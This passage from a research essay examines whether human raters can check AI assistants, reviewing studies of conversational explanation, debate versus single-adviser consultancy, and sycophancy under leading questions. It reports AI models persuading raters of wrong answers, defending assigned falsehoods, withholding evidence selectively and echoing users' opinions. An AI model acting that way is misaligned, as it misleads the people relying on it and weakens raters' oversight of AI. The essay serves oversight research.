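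His third and most serious objection is that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally give reasons for it, as a student would when a professor disagreed. If GPT-4 had been right and the consultant wrong, a good reply would also have added data, conceded small errors and kept the conclusion. To tell stubbornness from sound argument, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of conversations in which people challenged correct recommendations. They could then have checked whether GPT-4 defended its right answers differently from its wrong ones.

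If an assistant defends its right and wrong answers in the same way, its defence doesn't help the rater tell which kind of answer it has given. Suppose an assistant keeps its conclusion under challenge 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the rater's log-odds should rise by about 0.05. A rater who was 50% confident that the answer was right before the challenge should move to about 51%. If the assistant's persistence moves the rater to 75% instead, almost all of that movement is steering. Only facts the rater can check, or reasoning the rater can follow, would justify a larger shift.

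This applies to honest assistants too. Challenging an answer helps a rater judge it only if the assistant tends to respond differently when it is right than when it is wrong. According to Skills4Good AI, GPT-4 escalated in all 132 attempts. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, the model abandoned a wrong answer in at least 20 of 192 conversations, so people could learn something from a challenge, provided that the model abandoned right answers less often.

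### Conversation against other ways of explaining

Testing whether conversation itself adds to an assistant's influence requires a comparison. The loan experiment by He and colleagues made one and measured accuracy. Each person judged ten applications, first alone and then with the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers compared five groups of about 61 people each.

One group saw only the prediction. Another could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which features of the application mattered most or what change would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from chats in which they picked questions from menus. One of these chats also steered people toward the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chat powered by GPT-4, which chose among the explanations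 and reworded them.

The last two columns of the table cover cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right.

| Group | Overall accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept their own answer when they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chat using the person's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
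| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, so much of the over-reliance appeared without free conversation. The menu chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but people using the GPT-4 chat kept only 11% of their correct answers, significantly fewer than the 29% that dashboard users kept. They were no more likely than dashboard users to accept a good correction, and they were worse at identifying which features the AI relied on. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

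The GPT-4 result supports the view that conversation adds influence, but with some limits. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person could contribute at most three cases to the last column. The researchers added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up that was not in their preregistration, the plan they published before collecting data. GPT-4 also changed the wording of the explanations, so the extra over-reliance could come from fluent text rather than from the conversation. The dashboard was also interactive, since people chose what to open.

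The menu chat that used people's own reasons tests the adaptivity argument more directly, because it fitted the conversation to what each person had revealed. It did not significantly change reliance compared with the ordinary menu chat, which counts somewhat against the argument. But He and colleagues designed this chat to make people reconsider both their own reasons and the AI's, while an assistant trained on approval might use the same information to reassure them.

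*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger et al., 2026) came closer to comparing conversation with fixed text. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. A statistical model gave its own predictions, along with graphs of how each factor affected them. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. It predicted half of the 16 practice cases badly.

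During practice, one group could ask an assistant built on an OpenAI language model about the graphs, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers on the same topics. Everyone learned the true number of rentals after each practice case. They then made predictions on new cases without the assistant or the page, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

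| Measure | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals per hour) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about how the model worked | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where it went wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups did better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, though common sense and feedback may explain this. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the comparison, because the differences were so small. That is too confident, because an experiment with about 21 people in each group can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

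The design also gave the assistant little chance to steer anyone. The assistant explained graphs and did not defend a verdict, people didn't use it much, and they no longer had access to it when their predictions counted. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that conversation helps people find errors, and it barely tests whether conversation leads them to accept errors.

### People who argue back less

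A rater who is unwilling to object can hardly cross-examine an assistant. Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest that people object less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's first position.

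People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI, and that arguing less left them more open to persuasion.

The belief about the partner caused the difference in persuasion, since the researchers controlled who believed what. Why it did so is less certain. People who were already starting to agree with the other side would have had less to argue about, so their silence could partly be a result of the persuasion.

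These experiments measured only attitudes. The question of when it is best to exercise had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether people would accept more errors. Everyone also took part in a conversation, so the experiments did not test whether conversation persuades more than fixed text. Experiments on political persuasion have found that it does, but they too measured attitudes.

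The effect may be weaker in raters, because people paid to find mistakes have a reason to object even if they think the assistant will never change its mind, and they can ask for a source without trying to win an argument. Raters who do hold back miss contradictions that an objection might have exposed, but they also reveal less about their doubts, which leaves the assistant less to adapt to. The BCG consultants did object, and their objections led to more persuasion. Telling raters to challenge the assistant more often could therefore help or harm them, depending on how it responds.

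### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied only whether raters could question the assistant, while keeping the raters comparable and the assistant and its errors the same. Even comparing a conversation with a fixed answer would not isolate the effect of questioning, because conversations usually contain more words and more facts.

Researchers could deal with this by pairing raters. One rater in each pair would question the assistant about a claim, and the other would read the finished transcript. Both would see the same words, but only the first would have chosen the questions and had their own doubts answered. A third group would read one fixed answer, and comparing them with the transcript readers would show the effect of the extra material by itself. If questioning gives the assistant influence, the questioners should accept more of its wrong answers than their paired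 readers.

Keeping the errors the same is difficult because an assistant may correct itself when someone questions it. If researchers allow this, they are partly measuring how much questioning improves its answers. If they instruct it to keep its answer, it becomes an advocate, like the advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could run both versions, the first to see what happens with an ordinary assistant and the second to see how well raters resist an error that the assistant never withdraws.

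Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong answers, each group would need about 385 verdicts on wrong answers, and more if each rater gave several. The GPT-4 chat group in the loan experiment had 61 people and three wrong predictions, so it could provide at most 183 such verdicts.

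## The view that a rater needs an opposing assistant

The assistant decides which facts to supply, even when the rater asks questions. People who hold this view see that as the main weakness of a lone assistant. They worry most about selective disclosure, because a rater can't easily ask about an omission without some idea of what is missing. They propose adding a second assistant that knows as much as the first and argues for the opposite answer.

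### Ten facts, three of them disclosed

Suppose a rater has to choose between answers A and B and starts at even odds. Ten facts are relevant, and each doubles the odds of the answer it supports. Seven support A and three support B, so someone who knew all ten would put the odds at 2⁷/2³ = 16 to 1 for A.

An assistant arguing for B mentions only the three facts on its side. A rater who trusts it and doesn't consider what it left out reaches odds of 2³ = 8 to 1 for B. If the rater asks for evidence on the other side, the assistant can concede one fact and move on, still without saying anything false, and the odds fall only to 4 to 1 for B.

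A rater who knows that ten facts exist can do much better. If the assistant has all ten and is arguing for B, it would have mentioned every fact that favours B. The seven it left out must therefore favour A, so the rater can work out the correct odds of 16 to 1 for A without hearing any of them. An assistant gains nothing by hiding facts from such a rater.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both the subject and the speakers' aims well. For other listeners, competition is not enough in general, though it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

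A rater checking an AI output rarely meets these conditions. The rater usually doesn't know how many relevant facts there are. An ordinary assistant doesn't declare a side, and it may not have one. The theory also assumes that speakers can conceal facts but can't invent them, whereas a language model can do both.

The assistant may also not know all the facts, which makes its silence much harder to interpret. Suppose each fact favours the correct answer with probability 2/3 and the wrong one with probability 1/3, so that learning a fact doubles the odds on the answer it favours. The rater thinks the assistant had a 50% chance of finding each fact. If A is correct, the assistant will be silent about a given fact with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If B is correct, the probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Each silence then multiplies the odds on A by only 1.25, and seven of them multiply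 the odds by about 4.8. Since the three disclosed facts give odds of 8 to 1 for B, a rater who reasons correctly still favours B, the wrong answer, by about 1.7 to 1.

With an opposing assistant, the rater needs none of this reasoning. The second assistant mentions the seven facts for A, the first mentions the three for B, and the rater reaches 16 to 1 for A just by counting. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a general result from Milgrom and Roberts that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. Two assistants arguing for opposite answers meet this condition because every fact helps one of them.

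But the second assistant needs to have the facts. If it has found only three of the seven facts that favour A, the rater ends at even odds. Two copies of the same model will often have missed the same facts.

### Choosing what to check

Raters can usually check only some things for themselves. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analysed a listener in this position. A speaker wants the listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two things that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check just one of them.

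For example, suppose a summary has one score for accuracy and one for completeness, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The summary is good enough if the two scores add up to at least 1. A rater who always checks accuracy, and accepts the summary if that score is at least 1/2, makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. A rater who lets the assistant choose which score to reveal, and accepts only if it is at least 2/3, is wrong about 17% of the time. The assistant will reveal the higher score, so if that score is low, the rater knows the other is low too. A rater with time for one check can therefore do well by asking for the assistant's best evidence and holding it to a high standard.

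This doesn't work when a single flaw spoils the whole answer. Suppose an argument has two steps, each sound half the time, and the rater should accept it only if both are sound. The assistant vouches for both. If the rater always checks only the first step, they accept every argument whose only flaw is in the second, which is 25% of all arguments. If the rater picks a step at random, they accept half of the arguments with exactly one flaw, which is again 25% of all arguments. No other rule does better, and asking the assistant which step to check doesn't help because it will name a sound one.

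An opponent that knows where the flaw is will name the flawed step. The rater checks that step and never makes a mistake. If both steps are sound, the opponent has to name a sound one, and the rater finds no flaw in it.

This is close to the original case for debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. In the 2018 version, the judge had to examine only one part of the argument, and punished any exposed lie as heavily as possible. The idea, as described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), is that training systems to win such debates should make them truthful as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

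Without an opponent, an assistant may find it no harder to convince a rater of a lie than of the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false positions to people who had little confidence in their own answer. The models were less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods to people who were already confident of the truth, but those people need an assistant less.

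### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, one informed adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. At least four experiments have made this comparison with human judges.

Michael and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, each cut down to two possible answers. Judges could not read the story. The debaters and consultants were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. They had the full text and could reveal short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Consultants had twice as much space as each debater, so judges could see the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round. The researchers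 also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked similar questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 judges gave 953 verdicts.

Both experiments used fiction because judges would have no prior opinion about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 68 people with existing views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them in both formats.

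Carro and colleagues ran the most recent of the four studies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. They chose little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person judged only one question.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges before or without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
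| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Judges were nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every test except the one with GPT-4. GPT-4 was poor at both debating and consulting. It often repeated quotations, and it lied so badly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87% correct) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

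The result from Carro and colleagues is the least certain. Their percentages fit 53 correct verdicts out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The debate score is also not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy within the debate group did rise from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant change. But because the group started below 50%, about nine points of the rise could have come from people dropping a false belief and then guessing.

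All of these debates may also have been easier to judge than real ones would be. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Choosing the most plausible wrong option reduced the problem, but a model willing to lie would be a tougher opponent.

### Evidence that questions did not bring out

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reviewed the sessions in which the judge was wrong. The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the mistaken consultancies with human experts and 74% of those with GPT-4-Turbo. Judges trusted the consultant too much in only 14% of the mistaken GPT-4-Turbo sessions. They often asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether an honest consultant had none to give or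 a dishonest one was hiding it. This is the same difficulty as in the ten-fact example.

Mistakes in debates often had a different cause. Among debates that ended in a mistake, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use the best evidence in 46% of those between people and 67% of those between models. More skilled debaters should make this error less often, although the dishonest side would also become more skilled.

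Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who always said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. After consultancies with human experts, the average was −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of that 0.24 shortfall. The judges got 74% of their verdicts right, but their confident mistakes cancelled out the gains, so their probabilities were about as informative as saying 50% every time. After human debates, the average was −0.89.

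Rahman and colleagues found something similar with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also came closer to isolating the effect of questioning than any of the experiments on explanations or consulting work. They compared interactive consultancies, in which the human judge questioned the consultant, with static ones, in which the human read a finished transcript of GPT-4-Turbo asking the questions. The human judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, and in debates it was identical. In both versions, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

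These results count against both of the other views. Judges who asked their own questions were no better protected than those who read someone else's conversation, and the consultant had no more influence over them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a person and a model may ask different kinds of questions and the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The experiment also used advisers with assigned answers, whereas an ordinary assistant might correct itself.

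Some evidence suggests that asking questions helps a judge that is itself a model. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultants for up to six rounds, its judgments became more accurate as the rounds went on. Both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive, but the drop was larger for the wrong ones.

Khan and colleagues made consultants and debaters more persuasive by choosing the most persuasive argument from a larger set, with a model as the judge. With consultants, the judge's accuracy fell, because the larger set helped them most when they were defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room for improvement in defending false ones. In debates, the judge's accuracy rose, because the debater with the correct answer gained more.

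The human experts in the earlier experiment fit this pattern. They were better than GPT-4 at arguing for either side, and when they replaced it, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies.

### An adviser that is wrong half the time

The main objection to these comparisons is that consultancy exaggerates deception. Most AI assistants give the right answer far more than half the time, and they don't usually defend an answer because someone assigned it to them. Michael and colleagues chose the design to represent a worst case of what RLHF might produce and to make the comparison with debate fair, since one side of a debate is always wrong.

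The data from Rahman and colleagues, who reported verdicts separately by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge, allow an estimate of how much this matters. Combining those groups gives the following:

| Correct verdicts | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

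So the consultant helped a great deal when it was right and did slightly more harm when it was wrong. Judges who first had the correct answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

If the consultant were right in a share p of sessions, and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

When p is about 0.70, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges achieved with debate. With an assistant that was right more often, these judges would have been more accurate overall than they were with debate. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, they would have reached 79%.

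The objection is therefore correct about overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that a rater can check a lone assistant. Even if the assistant is rarely wrong, the rater still has to notice when it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge, since one model defends an answer and nobody contradicts it.

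*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic consultant, one that defended the answer the model itself would choose. Both the judges and the advisers were AI models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and it chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about an article the judge couldn't see, 84% of those with no article and 71% of those with images. In the debate version, a second copy of the model argued for the other answer.

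The judges generally agreed with the adviser less often when it had an opponent. They did somewhat worse on questions the adviser got right and much better on those it got wrong.

The first published version of this comparison contained a mistake. A reader noticed that weak judges would apparently have scored higher by trusting the consultant. The researchers found that their code had selected sessions using the judge model's own answer to each question instead of the adviser's, and they corrected the results in July 2024. In the corrected results, weak judges with a lone consultant scored about as well as the adviser did by itself, and better than they did with debate. Debate still had an advantage when the adviser's answer was wrong.

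In the corrected results from Kenton and colleagues, an opponent makes raters more accurate when the adviser is wrong but less accurate when it is right. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, raters must gain more than five points of accuracy on its wrong answers for every point they lose on its right ones, or overall accuracy falls. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, they must gain 49. As assistants improve, a permanent opponent therefore becomes much harder to justify by overall accuracy. The case for one then depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

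### Mistaken, dishonest and silent advisers

*Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that a mistaken assistant misled its user more than a dishonest consultant did, even though a mistaken assistant has no reason to hide evidence. In the study, GPT-4 helped a second model, which stood in for a human user and had to answer four-option QuALITY questions with only an excerpt, a summary or none of the text.

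In one condition, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answer and told it to lie subtly. Users' accuracy was 3.6 to 7 points lower than with a truthful assistant. In another, they gave GPT-4 a wrong answer as if it were correct and told it to be helpful, and accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points. More than half of these users' wrong answers matched the one GPT-4 had been given, compared with a third expected by chance. They think safety training may have made GPT-4 reluctant to lie, which would not stop it from defending something it had been told was true.

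Seeing part of the story made the users harder to mislead but did not fully protect them. They also scored at least 16 points higher with a misleading assistant than with none, because the assistant still gave them a lot of true information about the story. The users were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the effects may not be the same size in people. But the experiment shows that an assistant can steer someone a long way while trying to help.

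An opposing assistant might not help much against this kind of error. If both assistants get their facts from the same faulty source, the one arguing for the correct answer has little evidence to offer. But debate has an advantage over just asking a second model, because the researchers assign one side to look for evidence against the first answer even if both models believe it.

A dishonest consultant does better by disclosing some genuine evidence and withholding the rest than by refusing to answer any questions. Some critics have suspected that consultancy makes deception look harder than it is, because a refusal would seem to leave the judge guessing and so deceive judges half the time, while the human consultants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues deceived them only 40% of the time. But the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending. An honest consultant has every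 reason to produce its evidence, so a refusal would be a strong sign that the other answer is correct. Partial disclosure gives less away, because an honest consultant might disclose the same things.

### When debaters know no more than the judge

Parrish and others ran the first two debate experiments with human judges in 2022, one with a single turn for each side and one with two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on QuALITY questions in either experiment.

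The debates may have been too short for either side to expose the other's errors. In the later experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge stopped after one round in 25% of the mistaken debates, before either debater could reply. But length can't be the whole explanation. With models as judges, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues got their best results after one or two.

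The evidence available to the judge probably matters more. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, the advisers had a story that the judge couldn't read, so even a biased selection of quotations gave the judge new information. The software confirmed that the quotations were real. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the advisers' arguments, a model judge became less accurate in both formats. They note that without a way to verify evidence, a dishonest debater could invent its own version of the story.

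Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions. When the advisers had an article that the judge lacked, debate usually beat letting the judge answer alone, but letting the judge read the article was better still. People who design rating tasks may therefore help raters more by giving them the source than by giving them two assistants who argue about it.

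When there was no hidden article, debate still beat consultancy but often did no better than the judge answering alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment from which Elasky and others similarly concluded that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

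Human raters often fall between these cases. They don't have time to read the sources, or they can read them but lack the training to see what follows from them. The experiment by Carro and colleagues came closest to the second situation, since its debaters had no private documents and differed from the judges only in what they knew and how well they could argue. It is also the experiment with the weakest evidence that people ended up better than chance.

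Combining several judges' verdicts may help. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Khan and colleagues reached up to 98% accuracy by combining six human verdicts on each debate, though pooling also improved the results of consultancy. Showing raters a short case for each answer before they start a conversation takes less work, and it made people more cautious in the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

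In all four experiments with human judges, the lone adviser argued for an assigned answer. None of them let a current model choose its own answer and gave only half of the raters an opposing assistant. An experiment that did both would show how many of the model's real errors an opponent helps people catch and how many right answers the opponent leads them to reject. It would need many questions, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in a thousand answers.

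## Whether the rater's own questions shape the answers

An assistant's "yes" is informative only if the assistant would probably have said "no" to a false claim. Most raters already have an opinion about the claim they are checking, and it tends to show in how they ask. Someone who remembers Marie Curie as a physicist may ask, "Both prizes were in physics, right?" If the assistant is inclined to agree, it repeats the rater's hunch, and the rater mistakes this for a second opinion. The rater is then more confident and may word the next question even more strongly.

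The assistant in the earlier example was right 75% of the time, so its "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose a leading question makes it say "yes" to 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls to 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. A rater who was 60% sure of the claim should then move to 69%, but one who still uses the old ratio of 3 will move to 82%. A "no" becomes better evidence, with a ratio of 4 against the claim instead of 3, because the assistant now says "no" to 40% of false claims and only 10% of true ones. So a rater who can't avoid asking leading questions should pay most attention when the assistant disagrees.

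### Early measurements of sycophancy

The standard tests come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined five assistants, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. One test added a hesitant, incorrect opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least. Another test credited famous poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the real poet when asked directly.

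Their feedback test is closer to a rater's work. They asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, sometimes adding that they liked or disliked the text. The assistants praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. A rater who mentions a first impression before asking for an assessment could get a similarly slanted reply.

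The researchers also looked for a cause in about 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. People therefore favoured agreement only mildly, though the effect can accumulate when a model is trained on many comparisons.

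### "Right?" and "maybe?"

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later trained against the behaviour directly. Newer models respond differently to leading questions, but not in a way a rater can rely on. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models released over about four years on 20 everyday decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. Each model had to reply "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

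The table gives the average share of "yes" replies for three ways of asking. In the "right?" and "maybe?" versions, the question becomes a statement with that word at the end, such as "Willow is the better choice, right?"

| Wording | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Willow the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
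| Should I go with Willow? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In the first wording, "maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than "right?", and the difference went the same way in 103 of the 106 models. Part of the difference may arise because "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Willow *might* be better, and agreeing to that for both names can be sensible. The third wording leaves less room for this reading, and the difference was smaller there but still 20.6 points.

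When the user added "right?", older models tended to agree slightly more than they did with the neutral question in the first wording, while newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's models did not become resistant in this way. The size and even the direction of the effect also depend on the neutral question used for comparison. When that question was "Should I go with Willow?", older models also agreed less after "right?" was added, and the trend across releases disappeared.

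When the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Every model that significantly resisted "right?" agreed at least as often when the user plainly stated a preference as when the question was neutral. This suggests that new models haven't learned to discount what the user wants to hear. They seem to react to the phrasing rather than the opinion behind it. Parikh can't tell whether they learned the phrasing as a cue or make some judgment that happens to coincide with it.

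None of these decisions had a right answer, so a "yes" was never an error, and a "no" could have been a refusal to choose. If a model has learned the answer to a factual question, the rater's questions may affect its response less, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to fact-checking.

*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested how the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy. Models were much more sycophantic when the user did not ask a question. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and it was stronger when the user wrote in the first person.

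Both studies found that stating an opinion draws agreement. Their findings on certainty are less consistent, since Parikh's models agreed more with the hesitant tag than with the confident one. The choice of models doesn't explain this, because none of the three models used in *Ask don't tell* (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) agreed more with "right?" than with the neutral question in Parikh's data. More likely, "right?" is a special case. It is such an obvious request for confirmation that developers may have trained models not to agree with it automatically.

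A rater may therefore sway the answer even when ending with a neutral question. For example, "I'm fairly sure this summary is accurate. Is it?" has the same structure as the sentence that raised agreement in nearly every model.

### Giving way for good reasons

A model that changes its answer after hearing the user's view may have been unsure of its answer rather than flattering the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistent their answers were, then suggested a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it had always given the same answer and 21.9% of the time when its answers had varied. The averages for all seven models were 10.1% and 37.6%.

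In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models treat a user's claim as information and give it too much weight. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions that the models answered correctly on their own. When the researchers added a claim supporting a wrong answer, the models followed it more often if it came from an apparently credible source, such as a reference work, than if it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. If the effect came mainly from seeking the user's approval, the models should have followed the claim less often when the user wouldn't see the answer.

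Resistance to users also had a drawback, since the more resistant model was also less willing to accept suggestions from credible sources. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind.

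All this helps developers decide what to fix, but it helps the rater much less, because an assistant that updates on the rater's opinion can mislead the rater even if it isn't sycophantic. Suppose the rater's own evidence favours a claim by 1.5 to 1, while the assistant's knowledge counts against it by 2 to 1. Together, they give the claim a 43% chance of being true. The rater says "I think this is true". The assistant assumes the rater is right 80% of the time, so it multiplies its own odds by 4, ends at 2 to 1 in favour, and says "yes". The rater then treats the "yes" as independent evidence favouring the claim by 3 to 1 and becomes 82% sure.

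The rater has now counted their own hunch twice and can no longer see the assistant's evidence against the claim. Even if the assistant gave the hunch exactly the right weight, its reply would still reflect the hunch, and the rater would have to correct for that. It is simpler for the rater to get the assistant's answer before sharing an opinion.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

An assistant can also reinforce a hunch by giving examples instead of a verdict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses the effect on a person who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule but doesn't realise that the assistant chose its examples to fit the person's hunch.

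After seeing some initial evidence d₀, the person assigns each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). If h is true, an example d appears with probability p(d | h). After seeing a new example d, the person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by p(d | h), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Consider first an assistant that ignores the person's opinion and draws examples from the world as it really is. After n examples, the logarithm of the person's belief in h is, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis,

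log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h).

The first term, the starting belief, stays fixed. The others measure how well h predicted each example, and their total keeps growing in magnitude. With enough examples, the person must come to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the real world. If the true hypothesis is among those they are considering, their belief in it approaches 1.

Now suppose the person tells the assistant a guess, g. They pick the guess in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 70% sure of a hypothesis names it 70% of the time. The assistant picks an example that would be typical if g were true, with probability p(d | g). To find the average belief in h after this exchange, one takes the new belief for each possible example and weights it by how often that example comes up:

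average new belief in h = Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h | d₀) / Z(d)] × Σ_g p(d | g) p(g | d₀).

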